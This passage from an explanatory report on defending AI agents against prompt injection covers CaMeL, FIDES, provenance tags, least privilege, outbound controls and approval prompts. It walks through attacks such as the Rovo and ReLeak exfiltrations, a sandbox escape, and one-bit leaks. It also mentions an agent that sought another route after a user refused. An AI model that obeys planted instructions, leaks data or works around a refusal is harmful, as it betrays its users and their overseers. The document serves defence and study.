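| "Summarize ticket" (dual model) | The ticket, its comments and similar tickets go to one model that can search and post replies. Its answer goes to the browser with any images. | The ticket and comments go to a quarantined model without tools. The software displays its answer as plain text. |
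| "Tell this customer when their repair is booked" (plan then execute) | The model reads the ticket, then decides what to look up and whom to write to. | The model plans a lookup of this customer's booking and a reply on this ticket. The software then runs those two steps, using the customer number from the account record. |
| "Why are complaints about leaks up this month?" (map-reduce) | Hundreds of tickets enter one context, where each can affect how the model reads the rest. | One model per ticket fills in a short form. Code counts the forms, and the manager sees the totals. |

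The manager's question shows that developers don't have to foresee every request. A planner can write a new plan for an unfamiliar question, as long as the steps don't depend on the tickets' contents. The manager loses an assistant that can decide for itself to investigate something odd in a ticket, but an attacker would use a ticket to exploit that same freedom.

### CaMeL

A dual model protects the choice of tools but not the values the tools receive. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) pointed out this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper. Willison (2025) explains it with the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, and the quarantined model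 reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined model can return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

The paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and checks the values that move between them:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language.
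2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and requires an answer of a set type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a provenance tag to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on the system, the tag records the value's sources and who may read it.
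5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of Python code that allows or refuses the call based on the tags.

Each value has a tag that records its sources, and a value computed from other values keeps their sources in its tag. An address taken from an email is therefore still marked as coming from that email after any number of steps. A policy can then allow the system to send email to addresses the user already trusts, and require it to ask the user about any other.

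CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and capabilities were also Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem. CaMeL's capabilities are the tags, which stay attached to the data, so the interpreter can trace each value to whoever wrote the text it came from, even though the model can't.

The split also helps privacy. Reading an address out of an email is easier than planning, so a company could run a small quarantined model on its own machines and use a large hosted model as the planner. The host would see the request but not the emails.

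### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built a related system called FIDES at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people who may read the data.

When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read the result. For texts *x* and *y* with sets of permitted readers *R(x)* and *R(y)*, the rule for readers is

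*R(x combined with y)* = *R(x)* ∩ *R(y)*.

In the coffee-machine shop, staff and the customer may read the customer's comment, but only staff may read an internal note. Only staff may therefore read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted, because it is based partly on text the customer wrote.

FIDES can check two policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. The second allows a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. If the data had been labeled correctly, the second policy would have stopped both GitLab Duo's leak of internal notes and Cato's demonstration on Atlassian's help desk.

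CaMeL's planner writes its whole program at the start, whereas the planner in FIDES works step by step and reads trusted tool results as it goes. If a result would lower the trust level of the planner's context, FIDES hides it behind a variable name, as in Willison's design. The planner can then send a question about the variable to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer.

That form becomes part of the label. A yes-or-no answer can give an attacker one bit of influence, a choice from a short list can give a little more, and free text has no such limit. A company can therefore write a policy that lets an untrusted yes or no affect an action but does not let untrusted free text do so.

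Costa and colleagues tested FIDES using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent let 152 injections succeed. FIDES let 21 succeed with its policies switched off and none with them on. An ordinary agent with labels and policies also let none succeed, so the policies blocked the attacks, and the hidden variables mainly helped the agent complete more legitimate tasks.

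The result needs two qualifications. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A company would have to label its fields without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only changed text, without affecting the agent's actions or leaking confidential data.

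### A tagged address, from comment to blocked message

Suppose the support worker tells the assistant, "Email this machine's repair history to the repair firm named in the ticket." A customer has added a comment with hidden instructions to give a different address. A system with provenance tags would handle the request as follows.

The planner sees only the worker's sentence. It plans to read the ticket, have the quarantined model find the firm's address, look up the repair history and send it to that address. The software reads the comment and tags it as untrusted text from a customer. The quarantined model follows the instructions hidden in the comment and returns the attacker's address, which is a valid email address. The software stores it under the name "address" and copies the comment's tag onto it.

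By the time the plan reaches its last step, the software holds these values:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | The customer (untrusted) | The customer and staff |
| "address", taken from the comment | The customer (untrusted) | The customer and staff |
| The repair history | The shop's database (trusted) | Staff and approved repair firms |

The plan now calls the email tool with "address" as the recipient and the repair history as the body. The policy checks the recipient against the list of people who may read the history, doesn't find it there, and blocks the call. No email goes out, even though the attack fully succeeded against the quarantined model. A stricter policy would block the call earlier, because the recipient came from an untrusted source.

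Garby and colleagues work through a similar case in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing such agents. When a quarantined model takes an address from an email, that address stays untrusted in every later step. The injection can't change the outgoing email's subject or body because the trusted program supplies both.

The stricter policy would also block an honest customer who correctly named the shop's usual repair firm. The policy based on readers would let that message through, but it would also let a dishonest customer choose which approved firm receives the history.

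The tags also have to stay attached when text moves between products, such as when a support email is converted into a Jira ticket. Otherwise the software will tag a stranger's text as a colleague's, and the policy will allow the call.

### The wrong text to the right person

A policy on recipients doesn't check whether a message is true. In the repair-booking example, the plan fixes who gets the reply, but if a quarantined model drafts the reply after reading the ticket, text in the ticket can change what the reply says. The shop might promise its customer a refund that nobody approved, and the customer could hold the shop to it.

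Summaries have the same weakness. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent uses the right tools in the right order but delivers nothing useful. They note that a stricter policy could also require the message content to be trusted. That would block the altered summary, along with every honest summary of a stranger's email.

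*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that CaMeL's designers explicitly leave this problem aside, and warns that the gap will grow as people act on more text from agents. For a "Summarize ticket" button, false text is the main harm left once the model has no tools and no way to send data out. Quarantine therefore helps least with the feature's ordinary purpose, giving the worker an accurate account of the ticket. Showing the original comment beside each point in the summary would help the worker check the summary.

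Other requests require the assistant to take its instructions from untrusted text. A developer who tells a coding agent to work on a Jira ticket wants it to do what the ticket describes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading, because if the steps are in the untrusted text, the planner can't write them down without seeing that text.

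FIDES offers a partial solution. The planner can ask a quarantined model to choose from a list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply, and then follow the plan for that choice. An attacker can pick an item from the list but can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this "branch steering" and leaves a defence against it to future work. The risk depends on the list's contents. A choice between two departments is fairly harmless, but if the list includes "issue refund", whoever wrote the ticket can decide that a refund is issued.

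Someone also has to write and update the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden and add that frequent approval requests will tire users.

### How a yes-or-no answer can leak a secret

Tags that follow data can miss a secret that affects which message the system sends, even if no part of it appears in the message. Dongol (2026) proved this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* for a small model of an agent with CaMeL-style tags. Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle verified every step.

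In the proofs, Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't also leak. A stricter definition, under which nothing an outsider receives could depend on private data, would rule out useful products such as an assistant that tells people when its user is free for a meeting.

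Suppose the user has authorized the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes the agent send the calendar, it still counts as secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the injection makes it send a password reset code, it does not count as secure, because no email would make the reference agent do that.

The same leak through a yes-or-no answer can happen at the help desk. An internal note records a secret *s*, which is 1 if the shop has approved a refund and 0 if it has not. The customer isn't supposed to know this yet. Under the plan, the quarantined model reads both the ticket and the note and answers whether the customer wants a phone call. If the answer is yes, the software sends the standard message "We will call you," and if it is no, the software sends "We will reply by email."

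The correct answer depends only on the ticket. This customer doesn't ask for a call, so the answer should be no. But the ticket also contains a prompt injection that makes the model answer yes if the note records an approved refund and no otherwise.

| Secret in the note | Message from the reference agent | Message under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | "We will reply by email." | "We will reply by email." |
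| *s* = 1 | "We will reply by email." | "We will call you." |

The customer learns *s* from the message. Both messages pass the tag check because the shop wrote them in advance and anyone may read them. The answer is tagged as coming from the note, but the software uses it only to choose a branch and never copies it into the message.

An attacker who learns only one bit from each ticket can learn more by sending more tickets. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish slightly more than a million. If the code stayed the same and the plan passed it to the quarantined model every time, 20 tickets could reveal the whole code.

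The simplest remedy is not to give the model the note. The model doesn't need the refund details to determine whether a customer wants a call, and its answer can't depend on a note it never receives. More generally, a quarantined model should get the untrusted text and as little private data as possible.

A system can also tag values with the conditions that led to them. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to do this, but Dongol's proofs don't cover that mode. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Garby and colleagues report two problems in CaMeL. The interpreter can miss that a value depends on a condition when the program skips a branch that would have changed the value. A loop that retries after a failure can also leak information, because whether a policy refused a call may depend on a secret.

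Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs about FIDES cover direct copying but not leaks through the order or choice of tool calls. They consider full protection too restrictive because, once the agent had read anything secret, it would essentially forbid any action an outsider could see.

### Which designs pass

An agent can also do harm without leaking a secret, for example by deleting files or sending messages nobody asked for. A second paper from November 2026, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), applies the same comparison to actions. An agent passes this test if the attacker can't make it do anything that the reference agent couldn't do given the same trusted inputs. The table gives the results for small example agents.

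| Design | No new leaks | No new actions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Fails | Fails |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | Fails | Fails |
| Allowing only approved web addresses | Passes | Fails |
| Dual model without tags | Fails | Passes |
| Dual model with tags | Passes | Passes |
| Removing risky tools before or at the first untrusted read | Passes | Passes |
| Removing them after that read | Fails | Fails |
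| Returning the tools while old text is still in the context | Fails | Fails |
| Returning them only in a fresh session | Passes | Passes |

The dual-model designs with and without tags follow the same plan. They read private notes and an email, have the quarantined model write a reply from both, and send it. Without tags, the injection puts the notes in the reply. Tags prevent this because the software refuses to send any reply based on the notes, but that blocks harmless ones as well. The tagged design still leaks if the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer, as in the refund example.

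Spotlighting fails under Dongol's assumption of the worst possible model, one that obeys marked text as readily as unmarked text. This result doesn't contradict tests in which marking reduced attacks.

Restricting fetches to approved addresses passes the leak test only for the attacks in that example. An injection could make the AI feature fetch an approved page if a secret bit is 0 and try a forbidden page if it is 1. An attacker who could see whether the approved page was fetched would learn the bit.

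Dongol's "fence" removes tools at the first read of untrusted text. It has the strongest result in the table because the proof covers every plan, whatever the untrusted text says. But the proof relies on assumptions about how the model misbehaves, including that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model doesn't look at a secret to decide when to obey. The product must also send every call through the check and give the attacker no sign of a refusal.

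The last rows of the table matter for a help-desk assistant that keeps one session open all day. If the software restores the assistant's reply tool for each new ticket but leaves earlier tickets in its context, an instruction in a morning ticket can still cause the assistant to use the tool in the afternoon. Starting a new session for each ticket fixes this, unless the assistant loads saved memories that an earlier ticket has altered. The software has to treat those memories as untrusted text too.

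A fence can also make a product useless and still pass both tests, because the reference agent has the same fence. In the help desk, removing the reply tool as soon as the assistant reads a ticket works for "Summarize ticket" but makes "Answer this customer" impossible.

Dongol's support-desk example shows how to keep the reply. The agent may send order details only to a customer who gives the right name and postcode. In the unsafe version, a quarantined model receives the correct details and the customer's email, and reports whether they match. An injection in the email can make the model report a match for any order, so the same email can unlock every order. This design passes both tests in the table, because an honest customer who knew the details would get the same reply. It fails a stricter test that considers leaks and actions together, because no single honest email could unlock two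 customers' orders.

In the repaired version, the quarantined model only copies the name and postcode it finds in the email, and ordinary code compares them with the order. An attacker can make the model copy the wrong name, but still has to know the right one to see the order.

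## The case for limiting access, ways out and unapproved actions

The repaired support desk protects customers' orders because ordinary code decides who sees them. Some people apply the same idea to products in which the model still reads strangers' text and chooses its own tools, enforcing the trust boundary by restricting permissions and the ways data can leave. They assume an attacker will sometimes control the model, so they use ordinary security controls to limit what the attacker could then read, send or change.

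### Planning for a model that fails

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, because a successful injection can do the same harm. The most important safeguards are therefore deterministic. They use ordinary software to restrict the system's actions, whatever the model has read. Marking text as data still helps by making attacks harder. David C says that if an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

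David C's rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it reads. The rule came from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It is easy to apply to a stranger's email. The stranger can't use the company's tools, so a model reading the email shouldn't be able to either.

The rule is harder to apply to the help desk, because a customer can't see internal notes or other people's tickets. On a strict reading, the assistant could summarize a complaint only from what that customer already knows. It couldn't answer the manager's question about leaks, which involves hundreds of customers who aren't allowed to read each other's tickets. But David C's example is about privileged tools, and a looser version of the rule that takes away those tools but lets the model keep reading would work for both requests.

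Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, offers a more flexible rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions, or the actions must pass some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes inside the product, such as deleting a ticket.

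The coffee-machine shop could satisfy the rule in three ways. With A and B, the assistant reads tickets and customer records but only drafts replies, which the worker sends. With B and C, it can look up records and send messages but reads only text written by staff. With A and C, it answers customers on its own, using only public help pages.

Meta also allows an agent to switch between these combinations during a session if the switch breaks the attacker's path. For example, the assistant could look up a spare part on the web, then permanently lose its web access before it opens the customer's record. Instructions from a malicious web page would still be in the context, but the assistant could no longer send the record anywhere.

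Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false answers and that a person may approve a harmful action without thinking. The combination of A and C also depends on what a company counts as sensitive. A chatbot that reads only public help pages has no secrets to leak, but a customer might still get it to promise a refund in the shop's name.

### Access for one task

Most of the assistants in these cases had all the access of the person using them. Least privilege, a much older security principle, would give an assistant only the permissions it needs for the current task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and Jiang, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action that exceeds this minimum. By that definition, the GitLab Duo theft was an escalation, even though the victim had permission to read the private code.

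OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends credentials that cover one task and soon expire. In the help desk, they could work like this:

1. The worker clicks "Summarize ticket" on ticket 4812. The help desk records the task, the worker who started it and the assistant that will do it.
2. The help desk issues a credential that allows the assistant to read ticket 4812 for the next five minutes.
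3. The assistant's software sends the credential to the ticket database, which checks it on every request.
4. A comment in the ticket tricks the model into asking for ticket 4813, and the database refuses.

The database makes the check because an attacker who controls the model can't influence the database. The credential stays out of the model's context, so the model can't repeat it in an answer.

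GitLab similarly limits its agents that run as automated jobs, which can reach private data only within one top-level group of projects. Its chat agents have no such limit and can reach even public projects that the user has never joined, where strangers can write. GitLab says that if these agents have all the available tools, their security depends mainly on human approval.

Developers can also limit an agent's tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and proposes revealing risky tools only when the task needs them and someone has authorized their use. The help-desk assistant could start with read-only tools and get the reply tool only when the worker asks for a reply.

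Splitting the tools between two agents may still let secrets leak. GitLab suggests that one agent could read a merge request and write notes, and a second could turn the notes into a public comment without seeing the original. But the first agent in GitLab's example can also open and search files. An injection could make it copy a password into its notes, and the second agent might then publish the password.

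### Who will see the reply

Even an assistant with exactly the user's access can leak data if other people see its answer. GitLab Duo did this when it summarized internal notes in a public review. One remedy is to let the assistant read only what everyone who will see the reply is allowed to read. If *A* is the set of people who will see the reply and *R(d)* is the set of people who may read document *d*, the assistant may retrieve *d* only if

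*A* ⊆ *R(d)*.

Provenance tags can enforce a similar rule after the model has read a document. Applying the rule before retrieval is simpler because the software doesn't have to track data through the model's answer, but it requires identifying the readers at the start.

The table combines these limits for four requests in the coffee-machine shop.

| Request | Who will see the result | What the assistant may read | What it may do |
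|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize ticket" | The worker | This ticket, with its internal notes | Nothing else |
| "Draft a reply" | The worker and the customer | The ticket's public comments, this customer's orders and public help pages | Nothing else; the worker sends the draft |
| "Find similar tickets" | The worker | Tickets about the same product that the worker may open | Search |
| "Refund this order" | The customer and the accounts staff | This order | Make one refund, up to the price paid, after the worker approves it |

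Suppose a customer's ticket contains instructions to collect other customers' addresses. For the first two requests, the assistant can't reach those addresses. For the third, it can, because the worker needs to see other people's tickets. The worker is the only intended reader, but an image in the answer could still send the addresses to the attacker. Access limits therefore reduce what an attacker can steal through an injection, but the shop still has to control the ways out.

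An approval step for outgoing replies wouldn't be enough either. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts responses. Even if sending a response requires approval, the agent can still read sensitive records, and the data can still leave by another permitted route.

### Five ways out

Data can leave an assistant in at least five ways besides a message that it sends openly.

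| Way out | What makes the connection | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser, or a service that fetches images for it | Show only images stored in the product |
| Link in an answer | The user's browser, after a click | Remove links that the model wrote itself |
| Fetched web address | The product's own servers | Open only addresses supplied by the user or a trusted source |
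| Generated file | Any program that opens or processes the file | Remove outside links before saving it |
| Code execution | The computer that runs the code | Run the code without a network connection |

A tool that fetches web pages also sends data out, because every fetch gives the address to whoever runs the website. If the model can write the address, it can put a stolen document in it. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by trusted sources and none that it has constructed itself. A choice from 1,000 fixed addresses can still leak about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024, but that is much less than an address written by the model, which can hold whole sentences.

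A list of approved websites gives weaker protection when a site on the list fetches other addresses. Bing did this in SearchLeak, and a Microsoft Teams service did it in EchoLeak. In the SearchLeak case, the Cloud Security Alliance notes that the browser's security policy allowed requests to Bing. Anyone who approves an address should therefore check whether it can forward requests to other sites.

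### Web search off, web addresses still open

In August 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that Atlassian's Rovo could leak data even after an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organization. In the demonstration described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the data took this path:

1. An employee uploads a guide to organizing tickets, which contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and asks Rovo to organize their Jira tickets.
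2. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence with the employee's access.
3. Following the hidden instructions, it adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site.
4. Rovo's URL-retrieval tool opens the address, and the attacker reads the data in the site's logs.

The setting turned off searching but left on the separate tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have thought that "web search" covered both. Rovo didn't ask for approval before opening the address, and when the employee later returned, the chat showed only the suggested changes to the tickets.

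PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, although in this version the employee uploaded the attacker's file. The term fits better if the instructions arrive in a support ticket, which PromptArmor lists as another possible source. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which gave attackers a second way to get data out.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but sent nothing more despite over two months of follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Atlassian's July fix for RovoBlast had closed one route for an attacker's instructions to reach Rovo, but Rovo could still open an address that it had written itself.

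### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato AI Labs had found. Some of the team had found EchoLeak while working at Aim Security, which Cato Networks later bought. All three attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved to answer an ordinary question. They differed in how they got the data out, as *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains.

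| Way out | How the data left | Catalogue number | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Copilot put data in an image's address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched it | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Generated file | Copilot saved a document with data in a link, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code execution | Copilot ran Python code that sent data to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

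Microsoft rated the code-execution flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction. Microsoft's defences against injection didn't stop any of the three attacks. Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers.

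The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products that protect AI systems, so it has an interest in a negative conclusion, but the image attack supports that conclusion. Microsoft had already dealt with attacks that put stolen data in image addresses, first in EchoLeak and again in SearchLeak, which also went through Bing. Each time, Microsoft fixed the reported route, and researchers later found another.

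Microsoft fixed the three new flaws faster than EchoLeak, which took five months. Cato reported the new flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the code-execution fix took at most seven weeks and the slowest of the three at most 16 weeks. That is progress in repairing reported flaws, but it doesn't show that Copilot has become harder to attack.

### Blocking outgoing connections by default

ReLeak supports the objection that limiting ways out will ultimately fail. Faisal notes that each ability Copilot gained, such as displaying images, writing files or running code, became another way for data to leave. If developers have to find and block every one, they will probably always miss some.

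Developers can block all outgoing connections at first and then allow the few that the product needs, so the objection is wrong to assume that new abilities must start with network access. A firewall around the assistant's software can refuse any connection to an address that isn't on a short list. When developers later add a feature that runs code, the code can't contact an outside server until someone adds that server to the list.

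GitLab offers this kind of control for agents that run as automated jobs, with lists of allowed and blocked addresses. It doesn't apply those network controls to its chat agents or to agents in a code editor. The restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability. That work is worthwhile for a help desk, which needs few outside connections, but it would be much harder for a research assistant that has to open websites nobody can list in advance.

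A firewall on the assistant's servers doesn't block every way data can leave. When an answer contains an image, the employee's browser connects to the image's site directly, not through those servers, so the web page needs its own restrictions. Data can also leave without any connection to an outside site. Cato's earlier demonstration wrote internal data into a customer's Jira ticket, and preventing that leak requires checking who can read the ticket.

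The code-execution attack in ReLeak also shows that a network block can fail. But a broken block is an ordinary software flaw, and developers can test for it by running code that tries every kind of connection they know of, then repeat the test after each update. Testing a model's resistance to injection is harder, because resisting thousands of known attacks is little evidence that the model will resist the next one.

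Blocked connections are also useful warnings. David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries to get an attack right, so failed tool calls can reveal them early. An assistant that summarizes tickets doesn't need to contact an unknown website, so a single attempt would justify an investigation.

### What a confirmation should show

Some actions, such as replying to a customer or paying a refund, have to reach the outside world. The product can ask the user to confirm these actions. A prompt that reads only "Allow the assistant to send a file?" doesn't help much, because the user can't tell what the file contains or why the assistant is trying to send it.

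*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks the user for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

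The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave each group of 20 a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
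| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt quoted the user's restriction and showed that the attachment came from the full invoices. Software that recorded the agent's actions supplied these facts, so the agent couldn't misrepresent its own request.

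More information seems to help, but it is uncertain whether organizing it around the effect helps further. After adjustment, the last two prompts differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even though half of all the requests were unsafe, volunteers with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. Real users see far fewer attacks and may be less alert.

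Good confirmation prompts also take time to read. A support worker who spent 33 seconds on each of 50 prompts a day would lose almost half an hour, so the product should ask for confirmation only when an action needs it. OpenAI names sending funds, changing records and contacting customers as such actions, and wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

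By these standards, the help desk needs a confirmation before the assistant issues a refund or sends a message to a new address, but an undo button is enough when it adds a label to a ticket. A useful confirmation prompt would read, "Send this customer's repair history to an address that first appeared in a comment today? You can't undo this."

An agent may also look for another way to do what the user has refused. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. A refusal should therefore apply to the effect, such as sending a particular file outside the company, not just to one command.

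### Approval fatigue

People who see too many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest test of this so far. Claude Code, its coding agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands, and users approved 97% of the requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they look more closely.

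In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. However, the check is itself a model that can make mistakes, so relying on it moves part of the trust boundary back into a model.

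Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with no real files to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. The decline over a session is still worrying, because testers started from a low rate and got worse.

Other evidence suggests that low vigilance isn't inevitable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds on a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another group first set rules for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

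The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they also reduced the share of unrequested actions that were blocked by 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and most didn't use the rules to decide anything in advance. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants saw fewer prompts, which concerned everyday actions rather than technical commands. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it supports using few prompts and writing them in plain language.

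People switch off approval prompts when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and 31, including some of the same reports, involved prompts that didn't explain what a command would do. A company that asks for approval of every action may therefore get less human review than one that asks only about refunds and new recipients.

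### Settings and defaults

When prompts annoy users, they often change their settings in ways that reduce protection. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Company administrators can prevent this by locking the settings for everyone.

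The default matters most for organizations where nobody checks the settings. On GitLab.com, the prompt injection detector is set by default to "Log only", so it records suspected attacks but lets the requests continue. Only someone with the Owner role can change the setting to "Interrupt", which blocks the requests. A large company with a security team may do this in the first week, but a small open-source project may never do it, even though anyone on the internet can comment on its issues.

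False alarms are a reason for a cautious default. Limits on access and ways out have a different drawback. If code execution is off by default, the people who need it will notice and ask an administrator to turn it on, and nobody else is exposed to its flaws. When it is on by default, a company may not learn that it has the feature until researchers publish an attack.

Updates can also add abilities that an earlier approval didn't cover. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write data, and recommends keeping new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them. Under that policy, a help desk that approved an assistant to summarize tickets would have to approve it again before it could send replies.

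Settings should also describe their effect. "No connections to outside websites" would be clearer than "Web search: off", provided it removed every tool that can make such a connection. An administrator can test this by asking the assistant to open a harmless address on a server the company controls, then checking whether a request arrives. In Rovo, that test would have shown that the assistant could still contact outside websites with web search switched off.

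## Where the three views disagree and what the evidence shows

People who would enforce the trust boundary in the model, in the design or in permissions disagree about whether a model can resist injection well enough, whether people would still want to use a safer design, and how many real attackers there are. The first two questions take much longer to answer than whether a setting blocks outgoing connections, which an administrator can check in a few minutes.

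### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test runs the same attacks against every model, but real attackers can change an attack that has failed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

AutoDojo automates this kind of test. A language model rewrites the planted text after each round, using only the success rates of earlier versions. One defence tested, a classifier called PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on all five models it protected. After six rounds of rewriting, 28% of attacks succeeded when it protected GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.8% did with Claude Haiku 4.5.

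People can adapt their attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

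By autumn 2026 the newest models had almost beaten this test as well. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed less than 1% of the time against attacks carried over from the competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether these low rates meant the problem was solved or the attackers were too weak. They built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents, which work in eight teams and share notes and their best attempts. Each agent gets 20 tries, so the group has up to 320 per scenario.

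In each of 100 scenarios, a model works on a user's request, such as booking a tutoring session. The planted text is meant to make the model use an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing a dangerous one.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Resisted 150 tries by Gemini 4 Argon | Resisted all 320 tries by Gemini 4 Argon |
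|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
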